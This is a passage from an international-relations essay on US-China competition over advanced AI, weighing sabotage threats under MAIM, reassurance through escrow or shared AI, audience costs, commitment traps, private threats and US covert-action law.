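*m* ≥ *V*,

where *m* is what it would lose by breaking the promise and *V* is what it would gain from domination. Putting $320 billion in escrow would restrain only a government that valued domination at $320 billion or less, and permanent power over every rival would presumably be worth far more to a government that wanted it. Patell and Guest warn that a sum large enough to matter would strain political feasibility, while a smaller one would be unlikely to deter an aggressive government.

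Economic growth makes this worse, because tenfold growth would make a $320 billion deposit easy to abandon, just as it would make a payment of that size easy to approve. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The second option would require a president to ask Congress to send something like the original Declaration of Independence abroad as a guarantee of good behaviour towards China.

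An aggressive and very powerful United States might also take its assets back by force, although the holder could try to destroy them first. Patell and Guest call escrow speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

They are more hopeful about less demanding situations, where a rival doubts that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Reassurance then only has to make the rival somewhat less afraid, and only until the situation changes. A measure that Congress could tolerate might be enough. But modest measures work best on a rival that was not very likely to attack anyway.

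### Restraint that costs little money

Several of Patell and Guest's proposals don't require the United States to transfer anything to rival states. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. It could also stop the Defense Department from using a special status that limits what Congress learns about its most secret weapons programmes, at least for weapons that come from AI.

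They also propose giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. This would appeal to legislators because it would shift power to them from the president. But Congress passed none of the three war powers bills that Patell and Guest cite, from 2014, 2021 and 2023. The wording of any new law would also matter. The 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by autonomous weapons that ended in an hour.

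Stricter rules on covert action would also hinder a sabotage threat. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders. A law requiring the president to inform more members, and sooner, would reassure China partly because it would make secret attacks on Chinese data centres harder to carry out. Congress would therefore have trouble supporting both such a law and a sabotage threat.

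### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr offers a third position, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to attack each other's AI projects, but neither would pay the other. Each would also gather better intelligence on AI progress and dangers, keep investing in AI so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-related harm. Preparation matters most to him, and it includes hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity, and training the public to cope with disasters. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient without disrupting American technological progress.

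Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that very powerful AI will arrive through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. No country would then get a single chance to dominate the rest. If he is right, China has less to fear from American progress and needs less compensation for it.

The plan avoids much of the political problem with payments. Stronger cybersecurity would be hard to describe as appeasement, and nearly all the money would go to American companies, utilities and local governments, so members of Congress could direct some of it to their districts. AI companies would also prefer Mazarr's plan to MAIM, because the country would help protect their data centres rather than expect the companies to leave them exposed.

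The promise not to attack would be harder to defend at home, because an opponent could say that the president had agreed to stand by while China built a machine that could rule the world. No budget or workforce would depend on the promise, and a new president could withdraw it in a speech. Mazarr himself says that promises alone would not remove the two countries' fears. Continued investment in AI would be popular at home, but it could look much like racing to Beijing.

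The promise would come under most pressure if Mazarr's forecast proved wrong and a Chinese project suddenly pulled ahead. The president could then drop the promise but keep the protected data centres, the cybersecurity spending and the support of the districts that received the money.

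## Whether leaders pay at home for threats and promises they do not keep

A president could withdraw a promise not to attack Chinese AI projects in a single speech, or abandon a threat to sabotage them by doing nothing. Either would be harder if voters punished leaders for breaking their word. Political scientists have argued for more than thirty years about how much voters do this. Most of their work is on threats to use force. There is less evidence on promises, and it gives less reason to expect voters to punish leaders who break them.

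### How an audience cost could make a threat believable

A president who is bluffing about sabotaging a Chinese project can give the same speech as one who would do it, so Chinese leaders learn very little from the speech alone. Fearon argued that they learn more if a leader who backs down loses support at home. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. Neither knows whether the other would rather fight than settle.

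*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011), a critical review of audience cost theory, explains that Fearon distinguishes two losses a leader suffers by giving in. The first is the loss of whatever is in dispute, which is the same no matter when the leader concedes it. The second is the audience cost, which a leader suffers only after making threats or showing force in public.

Suppose a president has threatened to sabotage a Chinese project and China has continued it anyway. The invented numbers below represent everything the president could lose from each choice, including the risk of retaliation.

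| | Carry out the sabotage | Back down |
|---|---|---|
| **No audience cost** | −15 | 0 |
| **Audience cost of 20** | −15 | −20 |

Without an audience cost, the president does better by backing down than by attacking. Chinese leaders can work this out, so the threat isn't credible. An audience cost of 20 makes backing down worse than attacking, so the threat becomes credible. If Chinese leaders understand this and want to avoid the attack, they stop, and the president doesn't have to attack or back down. But if they carry on anyway, the president attacks, even though attacking would have been the worse choice before the speech.

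An audience cost makes a threat believable only if it is larger than the harm the president expects from attacking. If it is smaller, the president would suffer for backing down but would still back down. An audience cost of 20 could therefore make a threatened cyberattack believable, but not a threatened missile strike if the president put the likely consequences of the strike at −200.

Public threats also help rivals learn who is serious, because a leader who expects to back down has a reason not to make them. But they can cause wars if both leaders commit themselves before either has learned how determined the other is, because each may then prefer fighting to retreating. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences, though later researchers have questioned this.

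### What survey experiments found

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that voters punish leaders for backing down. In his survey experiments, people disapproved more of a leader who escalated in a foreign crisis and then backed down than of one who stayed out. This held across a wide range of conditions, and disapproval grew with the level of escalation. Respondents tended to explain their disapproval by mentioning the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

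This would matter for Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to escalate in steps. A president who gave a warning, tried a limited cyberattack and then backed down might lose more support than one who backed down after the warning.

The basic result holds outside the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated the audience-cost experiment in early 2023 in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with two to three thousand people in each country. Leaders who made empty threats lost support in all seven, though the average effect was about half as large as in the original research.

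Leaders can reduce the penalty by explaining why they backed down. Levendusky and Horowitz gave Americans hypothetical cases in which a president did not carry out a threat. According to Snyder and Borghard, who describe a 2009 draft of the study, the president's control over the information people received early in the crisis mattered most. If the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible, audience costs "shrink dramatically".

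The standard comparison also mixes audience costs, the penalty for breaking a threat, with belligerence costs, the penalty for making one, because a leader who stays out has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger measured the two separately and found that people impose both.

Only the penalty for inconsistency makes a threat more believable. Imagine that 60% of voters approve of a president who stays out, 50% approve once the president has made a threat, and 40% approve after the president abandons it. The standard comparison, between staying out and backing down, would give an audience cost of 20 points. But the president lost the first ten points by making the threat and cannot win them back by attacking. If a point of approval equals one unit in the earlier example, the president would now lose only ten more units by backing down, but 15 by attacking. The threat is empty again, even though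 the penalty in a survey would seem large enough to support it.

Tomz's experiment also did not measure how much support a leader would lose by going to war instead of backing down. Trager and Vavreck made this criticism in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) and ran two large experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A similar study of AI would have to ask people about a president who had sabotaged a Chinese data centre and then faced retaliation, because asking only about a president who backed down would reveal little about which choice was politically safer.

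A threat also works only if the rival knows that the leader would be punished at home for abandoning it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this in October 2025 by putting 1,404 Americans in the position of the threatened side. Respondents read about Country A, described as either a democracy or a dictatorship, which objected to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Its leader either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or made no threat.

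Respondents then estimated how the people of Country A would judge their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Making the threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship.

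Ordinary people in a country that receives a threat seem to understand that the leader making it has something to lose. The leaders who would actually receive an American threat may not judge it the same way. Takei and colleagues cite Yarhi-Milo (2014), who found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. The experiment by Takei and colleagues also used the mixed comparison, so some of the 28.6 points may reflect dislike of the threat itself.

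### What happened in real crises

Surveys draw respondents' attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. Snyder and Borghard therefore looked at international crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They picked the cases that should have suited Fearon's theory best and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Voters seemed to care mainly about whether the policy was good. They also cared about national honour, whether or not their leader had made a threat.

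The Suez crisis is a clear case of a very public threat that was not enforced. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Britain and France issued an ultimatum demanding, among other things, that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the canal. Egypt refused. The two countries bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off financial help to Britain.

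British voters hardly punished the government. In September, 49% opposed giving Egypt such an ultimatum and 34% supported it. At the start of November, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% approved. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Critics in the Labour opposition attacked him for using force, not for stopping before he had achieved his aims.

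Snyder and Borghard address the objection that Britain did partly carry out its threat. They say that nobody in Britain argued that the half-hearted operation had fulfilled it, and that by Tomz's reasoning a token use of force should have increased the penalty. Judging by the polls, a simpler explanation is that many voters had never wanted the threat and were relieved when the government dropped it.

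President Jimmy Carter suffered politically when he failed to free the American hostages in Iran, but Snyder and Borghard doubt that his threats were the reason. In late November 1979, shortly after Iranian students seized the American embassy, 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. Carter's approval rose from 32% to 61%. But by March 1980, 60% wanted stronger action. Carter threatened military action to free the hostages only in April, after opinion had turned, and he lost the election that November. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished him for a policy they saw as weak and incompetent.

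Historians have found little to support the theory in other crises. Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs. President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962 was one of the examples that inspired the theory, and it should have shown Moscow that he could not easily retreat. But Takei and colleagues note that Trachtenberg's evidence suggests the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not take American domestic politics seriously into account.

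Defenders of the theory reply that leaders work hard to avoid the penalty historians are looking for, an argument the political scientist Kenneth Schultz made in 2001. A president who faces a large audience cost and expects to back down will not make the threat, so nobody sees the penalty. The threats that leaders do abandon will tend to be those with small penalties. Historical records could then show small penalties even if a reckless bluff would bring a very large one.

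Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens but think the reply goes too far, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats and researchers can see what follows. Leaders who feared the penalty should also have discussed it, and their rivals should have tried to estimate it, but the records of the crises contain little of either. Another way around the problem is to infer the penalty from how countries behave, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) did in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* by fitting a mathematical model of escalation to real disputes. Their estimates avoid the artificial setting of a survey but depend on the model being right.

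The surveys and the histories could both be correct. People who read that a president made a threat and dropped it do think less of that president, but leaders in real crises seldom back down so clearly, and voters weigh other things too. If so, the penalty for abandoning a sabotage threat would depend largely on whether Americans had wanted the sabotage. If most had opposed it, the president could probably retreat as safely as Eden did, and Chinese leaders who read American polls would have less reason to believe the threat. If most had wanted it, the president would be under pressure to act, as Carter was, with or without a public threat.

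### Broken promises to a rival

Fewer studies have tested promises of restraint, and their results conflict on whether the public punishes leaders who break them. Levy and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when a president promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then goes in ("backing in"). Americans disapproved more of this president than of one who had behaved consistently. In an experiment by Quek (2017), people also punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in the summer of 2021, in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), people were no less supportive of a president who backed in. They still punished a president who threatened to fight and then backed out.

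Takei and Paolino suggest that researchers may have overstated how much people care about consistency, or that it matters only at some times and in some circumstances. Either would weaken an American promise not to attack Chinese AI projects. If voters punish a president for failing to carry out a threatened attack but not for attacking after a promise of peace, they help to enforce threats but not promises.

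Patell and Guest also think it is unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments might punish the United States instead, but only while it still needs something from them, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage might need nothing. Breaking the promise would still have a drawback, since Americans might prefer to live in an admired country rather than a tyrannical one, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own.

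They do cite a 2025 survey experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible, but that experiment measured a country's reputation abroad. It asked 1,515 Americans about a massive military build-up by either China or Japan. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Reading this lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The drop for Japan, an American ally, was only 5 points and not statistically significant.

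The result still suggests that people judge a broken promise more harshly when a rival breaks it. If Chinese observers react in the same way, the United States would lose a good deal of credibility in China by abandoning a deal to share AI. But the experiment did not measure whether the American president would lose votes for it. Even the foreign penalty was limited, since reading about the broken commitment did not make respondents significantly less willing to work with the Chinese government.

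Patell and Guest's doubts therefore seem more justified for a promise to share the gains from AI. None of these experiments tested such a promise, and unlike staying out of a war, sharing costs something every year. Voters who disliked the payments might welcome their end, as many British voters welcomed the end of the fighting at Suez. Companies and workers who profited from the deal would object, but mostly because they were losing money, and they would object just as much if the president had never made a promise.

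The same arithmetic as before shows which promises a modest penalty could persuade a president to keep. The figures below are invented and assume that a president loses 5 for breaking either promise.

| What the president promised China | Keep the promise | Break it |
|---|---|---|
| A large yearly payment | −15 | −5 |
| Permission to buy monitored access to American AI models | −2 | −5 |

The president would stop the payments but continue the sales. Audience costs could therefore help sustain a form of sharing that was already politically easy, but they probably could not save a politically difficult one. Treaties might slightly raise the penalty for breaking a promise. Bearce and Cook (2015) note that scholars have extended the audience-cost argument from military crises to many other international commitments, but describe the results of studies of individual citizens as somewhat mixed.

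Escrow might also increase the domestic backlash against a leader who breaks a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that domestic audiences may dislike a broken promise more if it also wastes resources. A president who forfeited $320 billion of American assets by attacking China would have to explain the loss to taxpayers, even if they did not care about the promise.

Beijing would learn little from the promise itself, because a US government that planned to dominate China later would also make it, just as it would also give a gift it could not take back. The penalty for breaking the promise, like the assets in escrow, would have to outweigh the gains from domination. Patell and Guest find an odd exception. If the penalty were very large, an aggressive government might refuse to promise, but only if it would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused.

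### Vague red lines and disputed intelligence

Voters can punish an empty threat only if they can tell that it was empty, and leaders usually make that hard to tell. A study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing (1977), which Snyder and Borghard discuss, found no case in which a leader used a threat to create a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". When they issued a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. Fearon later acknowledged that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then back down, which his model does not predict.

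A president who did not carry out a threat to sabotage a Chinese AI project could easily adapt the excuses that Snyder and Diesing collected. The president could say that the threat did not cover the project because human engineers still approved each new design. The president could also claim that a minor cyberattack had fulfilled the threat, or promise to respond later with tighter export controls. If China offered a concession on something else, the president could say that the concession made sabotage unnecessary.

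Each excuse protects the president at home but also weakens the threat abroad. In the earlier example, the president loses 15 by carrying out the sabotage and 20 by obviously backing down. If voters might not agree that China had crossed the line, the president's expected loss from backing down is only 20 multiplied by the chance that they would agree.

| Chance that voters think China crossed the line | Expected cost of backing down | What the president does |
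|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | Backs down |
| 50% | 10 | Backs down |
| 75% | 15 | Could do either |
| 95% | 19 | Carries out the sabotage |

The threat binds the president only if that chance is above 75%. The true threshold would be higher, because voters who thought China had not crossed the line would probably see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack, which would raise its political penalty above 15. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to leave some red lines unclear. Their plan can still work if China fears sabotage for other reasons, such as the obvious American interest in preventing Chinese dominance, but it cannot rely much on audience costs. A private warning from the president to Beijing would create none unless it leaked.

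A line such as "fully autonomous AI research" would be hard to apply even if the president wanted to be clear. Foreign agencies would have to determine how much work humans still did inside a Chinese company. Much of their evidence would be secret, and their assessments could change. The Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union was sending fighter aircraft to Nicaragua, and backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising this was wrong. A president who regretted a threat over AI could nearly always find a new assessment to cast doubt on the old one, and Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment suggests that voters would largely accept the explanation.

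Voters would rely on others to tell them what had happened in China. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, argues that audience costs depend on whether citizens can learn that a policy is one they would reject if they knew what their leaders know. In his model they learn from the leader and the opposition, who may both distort the facts for political gain, and from media that may be inaccurate or biased. If both American parties accepted the intelligence about a Chinese project, abandoning a threat could do a president serious political harm, but if they disagreed about it, many voters would probably believe their own party.

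Chinese leaders could watch Americans argue over a sabotage threat as it happened. During the Suez crisis, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw film of a huge antiwar rally in London and cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Snyder and Borghard take this as support for Schultz's view that a democracy's threats are believable mainly when the opposition backs them. Public support from both parties would therefore add more to the credibility of an American sabotage threat than the embarrassment a president would risk by not carrying it out.

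Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out that a country may accept a large penalty for backing down (an "audience cost") today only if it expects a stable peace afterwards. A president who expected another alarm about Chinese progress within months would have less reason to accept that penalty. Threats could then push leaders into using force, but that danger is a separate problem from whether voters punish them for bluffing.

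Promises to share AI are even easier to abandon when the facts are unclear. An American agency could delay licences or quietly slow down the models that Chinese hospitals use. The hospitals would notice within days, but American voters probably never would. A president who wanted to end the deal openly could say that new intelligence showed China cheating. Even if China denied it and the evidence was weak, few American voters would likely believe Beijing over their own government.

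## Whether public threats of sabotage push leaders towards escalation

If voters punish presidents for dropping threats, a threat to sabotage a Chinese AI project becomes more believable, but it also leaves the president less freedom if China ignores it. A president who would otherwise have let the project continue might attack it because of a threat made in a speech months earlier. This is called the commitment trap, an idea from a dispute over nuclear policy.

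### Sagan's argument about nuclear threats

In the 1990s American officials promised an "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating" response to an attack with chemical or biological weapons, but refused to say exactly what it would be, which left nuclear weapons as a possibility. This policy became known as calculated ambiguity. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, argued that even such vague threats made the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons.

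Sagan lists five things that affect whether a threat is credible: the interests at stake, the harm the enemy could do in return, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from not following through. A rival can estimate all but the last before the leader says anything. A public threat should not change those estimates, since everyone knows that leaders exaggerate, but it does put the leader's reputation at risk at home and abroad. In Sagan's words, it "creates a commitment". The threat adds deterrence only by making the leader more likely to act.

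A threat can succeed fairly often and still make an attack more likely, as an example with made-up probabilities shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that China begins fully autonomous AI research, and a 10% chance that the United States attacks if it does. The overall chance of an attack is 4%. A public threat then cuts the chance that China goes ahead to 20%, but raises the chance of an attack if it does to 50%, so the overall chance of an attack rises to 10%. The threat would have made an attack less likely only if the chance of the president carrying it out had stayed below 20%.

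Sagan's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He did not say what he would do. When American officials discovered the missiles in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought his warning had made doing nothing more dangerous. He chose a naval blockade, but his staff had also drafted a speech announcing an attack on Cuba, partly to show that the United States "means what it says".

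Kennedy then made another threat in the speech announcing the blockade, saying that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Sagan points out that this threat would have pressured him to retaliate even if the launch had been an accident or the warning false.

The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that leaders worry about their reputation abroad than that they fear their own voters. In the discussions Sagan quotes, Kennedy and his advisers talk about how inaction would look to other governments and what it would mean for Berlin.

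Sagan also doubts that a government can keep its threats vague. In 1996 a Pentagon official said that a particular nuclear bomb would be the "weapon of choice" against a suspected Libyan chemical weapons plant. The reaction was so hostile that the Pentagon had to rule out a nuclear attack on the plant, which ended the ambiguity. Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep some AI red lines vague, but a careless remark by a general could make them much clearer than the president intended.

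A successful bluff can also make the next threat more dangerous. The first President Bush and his advisers had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991, whatever Iraq did, and later revealed this in their memoirs. Sagan expected future officials to make more explicit threats because rivals would suspect that vague ones were also bluffs.

### Testing the trap on American voters

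Political scientists later tested the domestic part of Sagan's argument in a survey experiment with 1,001 American adults. Respondents read a social media post by a fictional President Smith, who said North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. Some saw only this warning. Others also saw a vague threat, in which Smith promised a devastating response and said "all military options" were on the table. The rest saw an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons.

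In the survey's scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responded with either nuclear or non-nuclear force, and respondents rated how well he had handled the crisis.

Smith's approval after using non-nuclear force was about the same whether he had made a vague threat or no threat. It was significantly lower if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons and then did not. After a vague threat, people approved of Smith less if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't, so bluffing was politically safer than carrying out the threat. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear response. A follow-up experiment suggested that they had noticed the nuclear hint in the vague threat.

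These results are evidence against the idea that voters would force a president to carry out a vague nuclear threat, but such a threat could still trap a president in other ways. The researchers point out that leaders may act on the belief that voters will punish them, even if it is wrong. Allies and enemies may also judge a president differently from American voters.

The findings may not carry over to AI. Smith always responded with military force, so even when he "backed down" he was still punishing North Korea. A president who threatened to sabotage a Chinese project and then did nothing would probably look much weaker. Using nuclear weapons is also unusually unpopular, whereas voters might see little wrong with a cyberattack that hurt nobody, so even a small penalty for bluffing could be enough to push the president to carry out the threat. Public threats might therefore put more pressure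 on leaders to follow through with mild sabotage than with nuclear weapons. The greater danger would come afterwards, if China retaliated and the president felt obliged to respond again.

### When the public finds out

The sabotage that MAIM envisages ranges from small, secret interference to open attacks. What voters know and demand would vary greatly across this range. The table gives a rough guess at how people in each country would react.

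| Type of sabotage | The attacker's public | The victim's public |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden interference | Knows nothing unless someone leaks it | May never hear of it, or may think the project had an ordinary fault |
| A cyberattack the attacker does not admit | Hears rumours and press reports | May demand sanctions or a cyberattack in return, if its government names the attacker |
| An openly admitted cyberattack | May demand more if the project continues | Likely to demand retaliation |
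| A physical attack on a data centre | Learns of it within hours and fears retaliation | Likely to demand a military response, especially if people died |
| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Sees the country as at war | Sees the country as at war |

Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that cyberattacks between states are already normal, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. So public reaction would probably change most sharply when an attack became physical. But a cyberattack could also cause a crisis if it became public at a bad moment, such as during a confrontation over Taiwan.

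Voters in the country making the threat might demand action before any sabotage had taken place. If a president had publicly promised to stop fully autonomous AI research in China, a newspaper report that such research had begun would be enough to prompt such demands.

Mild sabotage might not satisfy them either. MIRI describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample. A president who had said nothing in public could accept a delay of a few months as a success, but one who had promised to stop the project would face pressure to try something more drastic.

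Leaders of a country threatened with sabotage have their own voters to worry about. Delaney considers Chinese sabotage of American projects, and thinks that avoiding nuclear war matters much more to Americans than gaining a decisive advantage in AI. That should favour a settlement, but giving in could look weak and help politicians who wanted a confrontation. The American government might avoid this problem by slowing down and citing worries about the safety of its own systems. The excuse would work much better if voters did not know that China had made a threat.

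Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down if China feared American superintelligence and had begun sabotage. Combined with his estimates for those earlier steps, this gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would delay American AI by at least six months. These are one researcher's judgements, but they imply about a 40% chance that the United States would refuse to back down even after sabotage had begun.

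Public threats to retaliate could also push leaders towards escalation. Delaney lists a public American commitment to severe retaliation as one way to deter Chinese sabotage. If China publicly threatened sabotage and the United States publicly threatened retaliation, China's leaders could feel bound to attack an American project and the president could feel bound to strike back. An accidental fire at an American data centre might start a crisis if it looked like sabotage.

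### Why leaders might threaten in private

A leader can avoid some of these pressures by making the threat privately. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) models a crisis in which the leaders making and receiving a threat both answer to a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible because nobody at home will punish the sender for dropping it, but it lets the receiver give in without being humiliated. Kurizaki finds that a private threat with limited credibility can be as compelling as a public threat that the receiver fully believes.

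Suppose Chinese leaders would lose 10 by stopping an AI project, and another 15 if their public saw them give in to an American threat. They would lose 20 if the United States attacked, and nothing if they continued without being attacked.

| | Public threat, certain to be carried out | Private threat, 60% likely to be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop the project** | Lose 25 | Lose 10 |
| **Continue** | Lose 20 | Expect to lose 12 |

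Chinese leaders would defy the public threat, even though they were sure an attack would follow, but would give in to the private one. With these numbers, the private threat works as long as they think there is more than a 50% chance that the president means it.

Kurizaki illustrates the logic with the United States' dispute with Britain and Canada over the Alaska boundary. According to Trager's summary in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), the lesson is that states keep threats private to avoid stirring up the public in the country they are threatening.

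Private threats may be only slightly less credible than public ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat made the country seem more determined, and public threats did so slightly more. Political leaders might judge threats differently from ordinary Americans, and might care more about what a private threat would let them concede.

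### How rivals keep each other's secrets

Governments can hide attacks as well as threats, and sometimes the victim helps hide them. Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, argues that states often intervene secretly in foreign wars to keep those wars from growing. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of the book, describes Carson's most striking example, in which Soviet pilots fought American aircraft every day during the Korean War. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. The American government knew about the Soviet role but kept it secret for about half a century.

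Moscow had good reason to expect the Americans to notice its pilots in Korea. According to Carson, both governments kept quiet because they did not want the war there to become a world war. If American voters had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, politicians might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union. Silence also showed each side that the other wanted to keep the fighting limited. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019) explains Carson's finding that the countries involved usually know who is doing what, and that secrecy mostly hides it from the public.

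This could suit the early stages of MAIM. If American agencies secretly disrupted a Chinese training run and Chinese leaders worked out who had done it, both governments could stay silent. Chinese leaders would know that the United States objected to the project, but nationalists in China would be unaware of any attack to avenge. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which would fail if the rival's leaders mistook the disruption for an ordinary fault.

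In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), Carson says that his theory covers secret intervention in wars that could grow larger, and that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other purposes. Sabotaging an AI project would usually be a peacetime operation, so the theory may not fully apply. Carson also warns that mutual silence may encourage intervention by making it less risky. If American and Chinese leaders each expected the other to keep quiet, they might sabotage each other more often.

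Keeping sabotage secret may also be harder than it was in the 1950s. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, smartphones, social media and private investigators make exposure more likely. AI projects have private owners and employees, too. An American company that lost months of work to a Chinese cyberattack might tell investors and reporters even if the White House wanted to stay silent.

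### What secrecy gives up

Keeping a threat secret lets Chinese leaders back down, but it also makes it easier for the president not to carry it out. Voters can't punish a president for abandoning a threat they never heard about, so Chinese leaders would need some other reason to believe it.

Secrecy also delays the risk of public anger without removing it, and may make the anger worse. Voters might be angrier about the deception than about the sabotage. If a secret operation became public after China had retaliated, they would learn at the same time that their government had attacked China and that they had suffered for it. The president would have to defend the original attack while deciding how to respond to the retaliation.

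American law is meant to prevent presidents from acting entirely alone. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to decide, normally in a written finding, that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), the finding must name the American agencies that will take a significant part and indicate whether the government plans to use outsiders.

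The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can instead tell only the eight congressional leaders known as the "Gang of Eight" and any others he or she chooses (Congressional Research Service, 2013). In an emergency, the president can also approve an operation before writing the finding. PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Presidential Approval and Reporting of Covert Actions*, says that the finding must follow within 48 hours. The president could therefore legally act on a sudden report of a Chinese breakthrough.

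These rules require notice to Congress but not its approval, though they give some legislators a chance to object privately. The intelligence agencies must also tell the committees if an operation changes significantly or fails, so a president who tried to hide a botched attack on a Chinese data centre from them would be breaking the law. Members who had heard about the plan in advance might find it harder to condemn the president later, although they could say they had opposed it.

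The reporting rules described here might not apply if a military cyber unit carried out the attack. According to PolicyRisk's overview of covert action, the law treats clandestine military activities differently from covert action by the CIA. The rules would also not cover an openly announced strike, because it would not be covert, but Congress might have to authorise the use of force.

### Whether the danger comes from the threats or the race

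Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the best-known argument that MAIM would cause escalation. They think the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gave up its AI project to avoid sabotage would lose roughly as much as if the sabotage succeeded. If they are right, rivals would often test the threat, and presidents would often have to choose between attacking and backing down.

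They also worry about attacks based on bad intelligence, and Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. This gives the rival a reason to strike early, while its evidence is still poor. He argues that countries had less reason to hurry under nuclear deterrence, because each side knew it could still retaliate after a first strike.

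*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes one way such a mistake might happen. American agencies see China buying large numbers of advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States attacks and China retaliates. China might attack first if it knew what the Americans believed. The article also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a new model in January 2025, even though American agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

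Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. Governments that can't see what their rivals are doing may attack too early whether or not anyone has adopted MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop its rivals. They think agreed steps of escalation, discussions about red lines and inspections would make such mistakes less likely. They also think the threat of sabotage could be useful even if it did not stop a project, because a rival might choose less dangerous methods or have to spend research money on protecting its data centres.

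They are probably right that removing the threats would not remove the fear. Patell and Guest, who explore reassurance as another option, also think that foreign governments might risk nuclear war to stop an American project that seemed to threaten their survival. But this reply does not address the commitment trap. Fear gives a president a reason to attack while the danger seems real, and a public promise adds another that remains even if new intelligence makes the danger look smaller.

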